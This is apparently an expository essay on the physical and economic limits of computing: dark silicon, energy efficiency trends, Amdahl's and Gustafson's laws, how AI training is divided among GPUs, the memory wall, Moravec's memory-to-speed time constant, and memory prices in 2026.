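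On the roadmap's figures, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9 times, or 16% a year. On the conservative figures, it would be only 3.7 times, reached by 2018. Doubling performance in each of the five generations would have given a speedup of 32 times. The paper calls the shortfall on the roadmap's figures a "nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and their ratio is about four.

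Limited power explained only part of the dark area. Eight of the 12 programs could not run more than ten times faster even with practically unlimited power, because too little of their work could be divided among cores. The study's definition of dark area is therefore broader than the one in the interview, since it includes cores that a chip could power but a program could not use. For one highly parallel graphics task, by contrast, the model put 4,864 cores on an 8-nanometre chip and left only 8% of it dark.

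*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) objected that designers need not leave cores off. The arithmetic partly supports this, since power is proportional to clock speed when voltage is fixed. Running every core at 71% of full speed uses about the same switching power as running 71% of the cores at full speed, and it gets the same amount done if the work divides perfectly. Designers must still stay within the power limit, but they can do so by slowing all the cores instead of turning some off.

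The roadmap's forecasts of clock speed were far too high. They implied that a 3.06 GHz Intel processor would reach 11.78 GHz at 8 nanometres, a figure that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues distrusted. The conservative forecast, a rise of about a third, was much closer. But Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were wrong to warn that multicore growth might end by 2014, and Moore's law soon after. They had expected fewer than 64 cores to be typical, whereas in 2024 AMD released a server processor with 192.

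Manufacturers achieved this partly by giving up the fixed power budget. The AMD chip draws up to 500 watts and Nvidia's H100 accelerator up to 700, some of them in air-cooled servers, so 130 watts was not a physical limit. Manufacturers also used transistors for memory, which needs less power than cores do, and for circuits that do one kind of job efficiently.

### Computations per joule

Energy efficiency reflects the combined effect of all these changes. In Koomey's data, it doubled every 1.57 years (19 months) over the long term, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Ideal Dennard scaling would double it slightly faster, every 16 months. But Dennard scaling cannot fully explain the trend, because it began with vacuum tubes.

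Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, the old rate multiplies efficiency by about 83 and the new one by about 14. The slowdown began before clock speeds levelled off, which is plausible because voltage scaling was already faltering by the 130-nanometre generation, the one before 90 nanometres.

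If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k each generation, so efficiency doubles about every four years. Measured efficiency has doubled faster than that, so small reductions in voltage and better design must have made up some of the loss. Epoch AI's estimates of the doubling time for AI hardware, from 2 to 2.7 years, are close to the doubling time after 2000.

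Some products did much better. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times more efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. That measure includes energy saved while the computer is idle. Laptops are idle most of the time, but these savings do little for a machine that calculates all day.

### The diagnosis of 2011

The National Research Council's committee concluded in 2011 that the slowdown in single processors was effectively permanent. It found no alternative to parallel computing, but also no good general way to program parallel machines. Most existing software was a single sequence of instructions, and programmers had mostly used the extra cores to run separate tasks at the same time. The committee also expected power to limit even parallel computers within a decade, and warned that performance would stop growing without better parallel software.

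It reported some promise in specialised chips. In data from around 2000, circuits built for one task did roughly a thousand times as many operations per joule as general-purpose processors. One group estimated that a climate supercomputer would need 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with ordinary AMD processors for the same performance. But designing each chip typically cost $20 million to $50 million, and only a few markets were large enough to recover that.

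AI later became such a market. Training a model largely involves multiplying big arrays of numbers, which thousands of small processors can do at the same time, so accelerators kept improving even though their clocks ran no faster than those of chips in 2004. A program that must run its steps one after another gains little from such a chip. Since about 2005, large gains in speed have had to come from dividing work among many processors.

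## Amdahl's law and the limit on speedup from parallel processors

How much extra processors speed up a task depends on how much of the work they can share. Nearly forty years before chip makers turned to multicore designs, Amdahl doubted that processors could share enough of it. In 1967 IBM asked him to compare a very fast single processor with the ILLIAC IV, a parallel machine that Daniel Slotnick had proposed. One control unit would send each instruction to many arithmetic units, which would carry it out at the same time on different numbers.

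### Amdahl's case against parallel machines

Amdahl (1967) observed that "data management housekeeping" had made up 40% of the instructions in production runs for about ten years, and that these instructions seemed to need to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve their share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

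A simulated object has irregular edges and uneven material, so processors arranged in a regular grid would not all have the same work to do. Amdahl estimated that such irregularities would cut performance by a further factor of three to ten.

Amdahl also thought that parallel machines were poor value. Two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the extra switching, but would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance. By a rule of the time known as Grosch's law, spending twice as much on a single machine gave four times the performance. This argument no longer held by the 2000s, when single processors followed Pollack's rule. Their performance grew roughly as the square root of the number of transistors, so two processors were better value.

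### The formula

Suppose that a task takes one unit of time on one processor. A share s of that time, the serial fraction, goes to steps that cannot be divided, and N processors split the rest evenly. The task now takes s + (1 − s)/N, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but s stays the same, so the speedup can never exceed 1/s. With s = 0.05, the limit is 20. Twenty processors make the task about 10 times faster, but a thousand make it only 19.6 times faster.

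Amdahl's printed paper contains no equations. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled showing a formula in the talk but neither publishing nor keeping it. He remembered that nobody in the audience challenged the formula, though some people thought he had put the parallel share of the work too low. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), Willis Ware printed the formula in a RAND Corporation report three years after the talk and named it "Amdahl's law". The tribute adds that Amdahl expected the operating system to take 25% to 45% of the ILLIAC IV's time. With 64 arithmetic units, the formula then gives a speedup of between 2.2 and 3.8.

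Amdahl meant his law to describe a machine with a single control unit, and he later supported massively parallel systems made of complete computers. But the formula applies to any job with steps that cannot be shared, including research that AI only partly automates.

### Gustafson's reply

In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. Denning (1988) pointed out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that this amounted to a bet that practical programs have a serial fraction of at least half a percent. Three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories won the money with a 1,024-processor machine.

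Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, tested three programs that simulated waves, an unstable fluid and a beam under load. They first kept each problem the same size, and 1,024 processors ran it 502 to 637 times as fast as one. Amdahl's law gives these speedups for serial fractions of 0.06% to 0.1%. They then let the problems grow with the machine and reported speedups of 1,009 to 1,020.

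The larger problems could not be timed on one processor because they did not fit in its memory. One needed 340 megabytes, and each processor had half a megabyte. The group instead measured how long the processors spent on work that a single processor would not have to do, such as sending messages, and calculated the speedup from that. If this work took 40 seconds of a 10,000-second run, the machine was 99.6% efficient, and the speedup from its 1,024 processors was about 1,020.

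Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gave the general argument. People with a bigger machine rarely run the same problem on it. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. Let s now be the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial steps. A single processor would need s for those steps and N(1 − s) for the rest, so

scaled speedup = s + N(1 − s) = N − s(N − 1)

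This has no upper limit. The table compares the two formulas for s = 0.05.

| Processors | Speedup on the same task (Amdahl) | Speedup on a task that grows (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 19 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |

Amdahl's formula calculates how much sooner a given job will finish, while Gustafson's calculates how much more work a machine can do in the time available. Someone waiting for one particular answer needs Amdahl's formula, and an engineer who wants a more detailed simulation by tomorrow morning needs Gustafson's.

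The letter s also has a different meaning in each formula. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time on one processor, and Gustafson's is the serial share of the time on N processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* shows that converting one into the other makes the formulas identical. In the example above, the larger job would take one processor 950 units of time, of which 0.05 is serial. Amdahl's fraction is therefore about 0.005%, and his formula again gives a speedup of 950.

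Gustafson himself confused the serial fraction of the running time on one processor, which Amdahl's law uses, with the fraction on the parallel machine. He gave the three programs serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200, and asked how the machine could have passed 1,000. But these were fractions of the time on the parallel machine, and his own formula gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020 for them. Newspapers reported that the Sandia group had overturned a basic law of computing, but Denning explained that both kinds of speedup follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about problem size.

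Gustafson's assumption is realistic for many scientific simulations, but adding processors may help less than his formula suggests. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, a problem twice as large needs four times as many processors to finish in the same time. Some work is also hard to divide evenly, whatever its size. Denning's example is a program that finds outlines in separate pieces of a picture and then joins them. Every processor is busy in the first stage, but in the second, those whose pieces contain little are idle.

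### Large cores for the serial part

In *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2008), Hill and Marty used the law to ask whether chip designers should build many small cores or fewer large ones. They measured a chip's size by the number of small cores it could hold, and assumed that a core made from the resources of r small ones runs √r times as fast as a small one, in line with Pollack's rule.

For a program with a serial fraction of 1%, a chip with 1,024 small cores gives a speedup of 91. Merging the small cores into larger ones, all of the best size, raises this to 161. A chip with one large core for the serial steps and small cores for the rest reaches 531. A hypothetical chip that could merge all its cores for the serial steps and separate them again would approach 782. A large core uses silicon inefficiently, but it is worth having because all the other cores wait while it runs the serial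 steps. Amdahl made a similar point in 1967, arguing that effort on parallel processing is wasted without nearly equal progress in sequential speed.

### The cost of communication

Neither Amdahl's formula nor Gustafson's includes the time that processors spend exchanging data. Denning added it for simulations on a grid. If the calculation takes time A on one processor, and exchanging messages takes time b on any parallel machine, then

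speedup = A / (A/N + b)

which can never exceed A/b, even if the program has no serial steps at all. If each processor instead keeps a fixed amount of work w as the machine grows, the speedup is N · w/(w + b), which rises in proportion to N. This depends on each processor exchanging data only with its neighbours, so that b stays the same.

In a typical case, Gustafson and colleagues spread a problem that filled one processor's memory over all 1,024 processors. Each processor then spent about 6 milliseconds per step calculating and up to 4 milliseconds on messages. Most of the message time was spent starting the messages, at 0.35 milliseconds each, rather than moving the data. Such delays are called latency, while bandwidth is the amount of data that a connection can carry per second. Engineers can increase bandwidth by adding connections, but this does little to reduce latency.

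If every processor has to communicate with all the others, communication time can grow until adding processors slows the program down. *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer for Computations* cites tests of a bioinformatics program that ran up to 30 times faster in parallel and was fastest on about 90 processors. A program with a serial fraction of 1.1%, in which each extra processor added 0.012% of the original running time, would behave the same way.

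### The argument from slow neurons

W. Daniel Hillis, who co-founded the parallel computer company Thinking Machines in 1983, had a biological reason to doubt that Amdahl's law ruled out parallel AI. In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *Neurobiology and fast computing*, he explains that neurons take milliseconds to fire, far longer than transistors take to switch, yet people easily recognise faces, which computers of the time could not do in any reasonable time. The brain must therefore get its speed from billions of neurons working at once. If someone recognises a face in half a second and each neuron takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row.

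This is good evidence that perception is highly parallel, but weaker evidence that slower kinds of thought are. A person who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 such steps, and the argument doesn't show how many of them could have happened at once.

Hillis was right about the kind of machine that neural networks need, although by his account his own was at least a thousand times too slow. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he says Amdahl's proof was flawed because it assumed that the problem stays the same size on a bigger machine. Gustafson made the same objection, which limits where the law applies but does not refute it.

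Végh (2019), in *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that simulators built from conventional processors cannot simulate a whole brain. Programs that simulate neurons usually advance in steps of one millisecond, and no processor can begin a step before its scheduled time. Végh treats these steps as the ticks of a slow clock. Starting a parallel job takes at least one tick, and so does finishing it, so for a ten-second run he puts the serial fraction at about 10^−4 and the largest possible speedup at about 10^4. He also expects AI programs to use only about 1% of a supercomputer's capacity.

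The calculation repeats Gustafson's mistake. Ten seconds is the running time on the parallel machine, so 10^−4 belongs in Gustafson's formula, where it reduces the speed of a machine of any size by only 0.01%. Végh's evidence from real simulators is stronger. SpiNNaker, a machine designed to simulate neurons, had to run about 20 times slower than real time to match the accuracy of a conventional simulator using steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A real-time simulator must finish every step by a deadline, so it cannot avoid delays by taking on a larger problem.

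AI models have no such deadline and do not copy the timing of real neurons. Most of their work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications on 2n² numbers, so large matrices involve a lot of arithmetic for each number that has to move. Végh's forecast for AI was wrong. By 2024, developers were training the largest models on tens of thousands of GPUs.

### How developers divide training

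A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. To train it, a developer runs a batch of examples forward through the layers and measures the error. The program then works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) would reduce the error, changes all the parameters slightly, and starts on the next batch. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so developers measure batch size in tokens.

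*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the ways of dividing training among GPUs. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the network and handles part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups have to combine their results for every parameter.

Pipeline parallelism divides the network by layer. One group of GPUs handles the first few layers and passes its output to the next group. The later groups have nothing to do at the start, and the earlier ones wait for work to come back. If there are P groups and the developer cuts the batch into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each group idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. With eight groups, that is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64. Better schedules can fill almost all of the idle time with calculations that no other group is waiting for.

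Tensor parallelism divides the arrays within a layer, so each GPU calculates part of every result and the GPUs have to combine the parts before going on, which takes much more communication. Some models also contain "experts", which are alternative sets of parameters. Each token uses only a few experts, and developers can put different ones on different GPUs. Large training runs combine several methods because each becomes less efficient when spread across too many GPUs.

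With any of these methods, the steps must still run in order, because each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the layer before it.

### Critical batch size

Developers can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches. A batch gives an estimate of the direction in which to change the parameters, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. Once the estimate is accurate, more examples add little. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a step with batch size b reduces the error by

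ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and b_noise is the critical batch size. Doubling a batch from a tenth of the critical size to a fifth makes each step 83% more effective, nearly as good as taking two steps. Doubling it from ten times the critical size to twenty times gains less than 5%.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because smaller errors take more examples to detect. How quickly it rises is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the sixth root of training compute, while measurements from 2024 suggested a rate closer to the cube root. If training compute grows a thousandfold, the batch can grow about threefold at the first rate and tenfold at the second. Training text would grow about 32 times under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of steps would rise about tenfold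 at the first rate and threefold at the second.

### How delay limits the largest training run

A training run has to finish within a reasonable time, so more steps mean less time for each. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this to estimate the largest run that is possible in three months. Their simplified network has 100 blocks, each of which needs four array multiplications one after another in every training step: two on the way forward and two on the way back. They allow 9 microseconds for the shortest possible multiplication, including the delay in the network between GPUs. No step can then be shorter than

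4 · 100 · 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, that is about 9 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with about 4 × 10^14 parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The paper rounds this to 10^31 and calls it a "latency wall".

Efficiency would start to fall much earlier, at about 10^28 FLOP, because GPUs would spend too long moving data. That was about a hundred times the largest run in 2024, and three years away at the growth rate of the time. More GPUs would still speed up a run limited by bandwidth, though each would contribute less. At the latency wall, extra GPUs would contribute nothing, like extra processors near Amdahl's limit of 1/s.

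The estimate is uncertain because the largest possible run depends on the square of several quantities:

largest run ∝ (batch size × training time / (number of layers × delay))²

A batch ten times larger or a delay ten times shorter would therefore raise the limit a hundredfold. Training for six months instead of three would quadruple it. But the model leaves out some of the work in a real network and assumes that the experts always share the load evenly, so real runs could lose efficiency sooner.

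Measurements on existing machines show that delays also depend on how engineers lay out the network. *X-MoE* (2025) timed exchanges in which every GPU sends data to every other on Frontier, an American supercomputer. The time was fairly stable from 32 to 256 GPUs, the most that one rack holds, and then rose sharply. The paper attributes the rise to congestion from other jobs, which slows traffic between racks. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) adds that synchronised training becomes more sensitive to slow processors as clusters grow. For example, if each GPU is late in one step out of 10,000, at least one GPU in a cluster of 10,000 will be late in 63% of the steps, and the others will have to wait.

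Some developers reduce waiting by relaxing the order in which steps must run. *Agora* (2026) describes training over the internet, where delays are far longer than in a data centre. Its computers keep calculating while they exchange updates in the background. As models get larger, the amount of calculation grows faster than the data passed between groups of layers, so the delays become easier to hide. However, *Agora* tested only two configurations, and the computers have to work for a few steps without each other's latest results.

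### Generating text one token at a time

A trained language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The calculation for each token has to pass through the model's layers in order. Extra GPUs can share the work in each layer, but they have to combine their results before the next layer can start.

*MCCL* (2026) describes training across a group of Mac computers at Skywalker Sound. Dividing each layer among the Macs would require two exchanges per layer for every token, and each exchange takes at least 0.59 milliseconds however little data it carries. A model with 32 layers would spend about 38 milliseconds per token on communication, which limits it to about 26 tokens a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a similar exchange among eight GPUs in one server takes about 10 microseconds. At that speed, the same model would spend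 0.64 milliseconds per token on communication, and the limit would be about 1,560 tokens a second before counting any time for arithmetic. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take at least six seconds on the server and more than six minutes on the Macs.

A company can serve thousands of users at once because their answers do not depend on each other, so its total output can grow with the number of GPUs, as in Gustafson's formula. A single long answer is closer to Amdahl's case. Serving more users also conflicts with answering each one quickly. GPUs that handle users in a batch read the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch, but *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that the data passing between GPUs grows with the number of users in the batch. The fastest service therefore needs smaller batches, which make each token more expensive. Reading the parameters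 also takes time, so the speed of an answer depends on the memory as much as on the processors.

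## Amdahl's rule that memory must keep pace with speed

By the 1960s, designers had a rule that a balanced computer should have one byte of memory and one bit per second of input and output for each instruction per second it executes.

A faster processor needs more memory partly because disks do not speed up with it. While one program waits for the disk, the processor works on others, and a faster processor gets through more of them during the same wait. All of these programs have to be in memory at once. According to Flynn, Amdahl saw the effect on IBM's System/370 machines, whose 24-bit addresses limited memory to 16 megabytes. Once a machine had that much memory, a faster processor got no more work done.

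### Where the ratios came from

The input and output ratio rests on measurements. Amdahl told Flynn that his group had studied the programs running on IBM's 709 and 7090 computers and found about one bit of input and output per instruction. A two-month study at the Livermore laboratory found 1.01 bits by day and 1.1 to 1.2 by night, though Flynn was unsure whether his notes had swapped the day and night figures. These are averages, so the machine's peak input and output capacity had to be much higher.

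The memory ratio has a weaker basis, since it partly reflected the price of memory, and Amdahl used twice as much memory when he designed the System/360 and 370. It may not be his rule. In a 1994 Usenet discussion, *Amdahl law, 1MIPS need 1MB mem & 1Mb/s I/O* (Keating and Gruen, 1994), Mark Smotherman quoted a draft textbook by Gerrit Blaauw and Frederick Brooks, who had both worked on the System/360. They credited Amdahl with only the input and output ratio, and Richard Case, another IBM engineer, with the memory ratio. Bell calls the two ratios the "Amdahl-Case rules" in *Great and Big Ideas in Computer Structures*. Blaauw and Brooks were well placed to know, but Amdahl does not seem to have disowned the memory ratio when Flynn asked him about it.

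Flynn guessed that the Livermore study was for Stretch, IBM's first supercomputer. Amdahl's memoir makes this unlikely, at least for any study he led, because he left IBM at the end of 1955, when the 709 was still being planned, and returned in November 1960. A date in the early 1960s fits better, and *Amdahl's law(s)* (1988), another Usenet message, also dates the rule to the System/360. According to that message, the rule applied to business programs, mostly big sorting jobs. But Livermore was a physics laboratory, so the input and output ratio held for at least one other kind of work.

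### Why the ratios drifted

In the 1994 discussion, Lynn Wheeler compared an IBM mainframe of the late 1960s with one of about 1981. The later machine's processor was 45 times faster and the memory available to programs was 66 times larger, but it made only three to four times as many disk transfers per second. The number of programs in memory at once had risen from three or four to between 20 and 40. Wheeler thought the extra memory was making up for slow disks, because a machine that keeps recently used data in memory does not have to fetch it again. By about 1992, according to Dick Wilmot in the same discussion, mainframes at peak load were making about seven transfers per million instructions. If each transfer was 4 kilobytes, as he guessed, that is about 0.23 bits per instruction, less than a quarter of what the rule requires.

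Gray and Shenoy (2000), in *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*, re-examined the ratios and concluded that they needed only slight revision after 35 years. The main change was greater use of memory, which fits Wheeler's figures. Designers still disagreed about how much memory a balanced machine needed. Amdahl had settled on twice the original ratio, and Smotherman quoted two supercomputer designers, Dan Siewiorek and Phil Koopman, who wanted about eight times as much for machines running many programs at once. The revision was slight in the sense that even a factor of eight is small compared with the growth in speed over the same period.

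In the 1990s Bell doubted whether such ratios still meant anything, since the same computer might serve one person or many. By 2005 he had apparently changed his mind. He and colleagues including Gray called the ratios "a decent rule-of-thumb" and applied them to a machine doing 10^15 operations per second. By the ratios, this machine would need a petabyte (10^15 bytes) of memory, and a million disks to supply data fast enough. They expected real machines to fall short and their processors to spend most of their time waiting.

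### Moravec's time constant

Moravec turned the memory ratio into a length of time. Dividing memory by speed gives a "time constant", roughly how long a computer takes to run once through its memory:

time constant = bytes of memory / instructions per second

A computer with one megabyte of memory per MIPS takes about one second to run through its memory. Moravec found this ratio throughout the history of computing. The first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million of each, supercomputers of 1990 had a billion, and the largest of the late 1990s could have a trillion.

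These are round numbers, and individual models varied a good deal. Moravec's best example is the early Macintosh, which Apple sold with increasing amounts of memory but the same half-MIPS processor speed.

| Model | Memory | Time constant | Moravec's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh (1984) | 1/8 megabyte | 0.25 seconds | very fast, but limited to small programs |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 megabyte | 1 second | tolerable with larger programs |
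| Mac Plus | 1 megabyte | 2 seconds | verging on slow |
| Mac Classic | 4 megabytes | 8 seconds | intolerably slow |

A program that uses all its data to produce a response takes at least one time constant to respond. Someone at a screen will tolerate a wait of one second but not eight. Moravec therefore expected different ratios of memory to speed where people were not waiting. Audio and video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes per MIPS.

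He explains the constant ratio by saying that customers ask whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. This leads buyers to correct an unbalanced machine, but it doesn't fix the balance at one second. If memory becomes cheap relative to processors, buyers who reason this way will choose more memory per MIPS, unless their programs need the two in strict proportion. Memory per MIPS did rise in Wheeler's mainframes, and Amdahl's remark about the price of memory suggests the same trend.

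### Does the brain follow the rule?

Moravec thought the ratio might hold for nervous systems too. Most of the brain's memory seems to be in the synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed 100 trillion synapses storing one byte each, which makes 100 million megabytes. His separate estimate of the brain's computing power was 100 million MIPS, so the time constant is again one second.

The agreement is weak evidence because the memory estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In comments on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, an essay about AI hardware, one reader estimated that a typical synapse stores less than one bit, while another cited a figure of 2.5 petabytes for the whole brain. The time constant is an eighth of a second at one bit per synapse and 25 seconds at 2.5 petabytes, and the uncertainty in the speed estimate widens the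 range further. A tenfold error is hardly visible on the chart of animals and machines in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (Moravec, 1998), because each division is a factor of a thousand.

Moravec's two estimates also rest on different assumptions. His speed figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do without simulating each neuron, while his memory figure counts every synapse. A program that saves work by ignoring individual neurons might also need less memory. If the speed estimate counted synapses too, it would be much higher. Moravec notes that a neuron can produce 1,000 pulses a second, so one operation per synapse for each pulse would be at most 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, the time constant would be a thousandth of a second.

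### The constant on modern machines

By 2018, supercomputers no longer followed the one-second rule. Summit, then the world's fastest, had 2.8 × 10^15 bytes of memory and a peak speed of 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021). Its time constant was 0.014 seconds. Khan and colleagues observe that computing centres find it easier to justify spending on FLOP/s than on anything else. The official ranking of supercomputers is based on speed on one arithmetic test, which gives these centres a reason to spend on speed rather than memory.

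AI accelerators are much further from the rule. The table compares Nvidia's H100 with its successor Rubin, using the figures Nvidia announced for Rubin in early 2026. Bandwidth here is the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

| | H100 (16-bit numbers) | Rubin (4-bit numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Speed | 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 22 terabytes per second |
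| Memory divided by speed | 81 microseconds | 5.8 microseconds |
| Memory divided by bandwidth | 24 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |

Rubin's time constant is about 1/170,000 of a second, and it would need 50 petabytes of memory to satisfy the rule. Part of the difference between the two chips comes from the number format, since going from 16 bits to 4 alone raises the speed about fourfold. FLOP also differ from instructions, because one instruction on an accelerator can start thousands of FLOP. But Moravec's examples count calculations, and a different choice of units could not account for a factor of 170,000.

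The rule has lasted better on machines that people use directly. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and eight cores, each carrying out 10 billion instructions a second, has a time constant of 0.2 seconds.

Accelerators can manage with so little memory for their speed because multiplying large matrices uses each number many times. An H100 exceeds Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 100 million MIPS, if one FLOP counts as one instruction, but it would take 1,250 H100s to hold the 100 million megabytes he estimated for the brain's memory.

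Moravec's description of the time constant assumes that a computer can read a byte as quickly as it can carry out an instruction. But an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory, about 300 times the result of dividing its memory size by its processing speed.

### The memory wall

The gap between how fast processors calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data is known as the memory wall. A job takes at least as long as the slower of its two parts:

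time ≥ the larger of (operations / speed) and (bytes moved / bandwidth)

A program's arithmetic and its memory reads take equal time when the number of operations it does per byte read equals the processor's speed divided by its memory bandwidth. *XQuant* (2025) calls this value the ridge point, and *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) puts it at about 295 FLOP per byte for the H100. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic circuits idle.

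Generating text for one user takes far fewer operations per byte read from memory than an H100 can perform. To produce each token, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses and do one multiplication and one addition with it. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does one FLOP per byte and uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds. Serving 100 users in one batch raises utilisation from 0.2% to about 20%. An individual who runs a large model alone could therefore pay up to a thousand times as much per token as a company with many customers.

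Larger batches help less once users' own data begins to fill the memory. For each conversation, the system stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. This store, the key-value cache, differs from user to user, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can rival the model in size.

Reading a prompt requires much less memory traffic per computation than generating text, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together and reuse each parameter. *FengHuang* (2025) found that Alibaba's open model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP to generate text as to read the prompt.

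Kung wrote in the 1980s, in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, that the hard part of designing a fast computer was usually getting data to the processors. The imbalance between processor speed and memory bandwidth has since grown much worse. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, estimate that over 20 years the peak speed of server hardware grew by a factor of 3 every two years, and memory bandwidth by a factor of 1.6. At those rates, the number of operations a chip could do for each byte it received from memory would have risen about 540-fold.

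Nvidia's GPUs show a smaller gap. Between 2012 and 2022, their speed on 64-bit numbers grew 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Speed therefore outgrew bandwidth by a factor of 4.7, compared with 23 over ten years at Gholami and colleagues' rates. But AI programs use shorter number formats, in which speed has grown faster.

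Part of the cause is geometry. A reader of the essay on economies of scale pointed out that arithmetic circuits fill a chip's area, while connections to memory grow only with its edge. Doubling the length of a chip's sides quadruples the room for arithmetic but only doubles the room for those connections.

Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which manufacturers stack memory chips and place them right beside the processor. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq instead tried putting all the memory on the processor chip, where reading it takes roughly a hundredth of the energy. But on-chip memory takes up so much space that both companies later had to add ordinary memory outside the chip.

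### Memory supply and prices in 2026

Almost all of this outside memory, including HBM, is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. DRAM once improved as fast as any other kind of chip. By Bell's figures, the number of bits per chip rose from about a thousand in 1972 to 16 million in 1993, doubling every 18 months. Chips with 8 billion bits appeared in 2014, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* projects that quadrupling this will take more than ten years, or over five years per doubling. HBM has also become more expensive per gigabyte, while the price of ordinary DRAM fell until the shortage of 2026.

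Demand for AI hardware caused that shortage. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year. Shipments rose about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. The entire chip industry took in about $250 billion in all of 2008.

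Prices rose more slowly in the fourth quarter, but supply was getting tighter. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters, and the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) describes shortages spreading to other industries that need memory chips, and warns that investment in new factories could later leave manufacturers with too much capacity.

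## Moravec's century-long curve of computing per dollar

Moore's law does not apply to computers built before the 1960s, because they contained no chips. Moravec avoided this limit by measuring the MIPS a machine provides per $1,000 of its price. This extended Moore's law from components to computing per dollar, and from chips back to mechanical calculators and clerks with pencils. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) gives this broad coverage as the main advantage of comparing the cost of a basic operation.

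### Rating a century of machines

The graph in Moravec's 1998 paper covers, by his count, about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The appendix lists most of them, with prices converted to 1997 dollars. ENIAC, an early American electronic computer that cost $600,000 in 1946, is listed at $4.3 million.

Speed is harder to convert. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the formula that Moravec devised for comparing very different machines:

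speed = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

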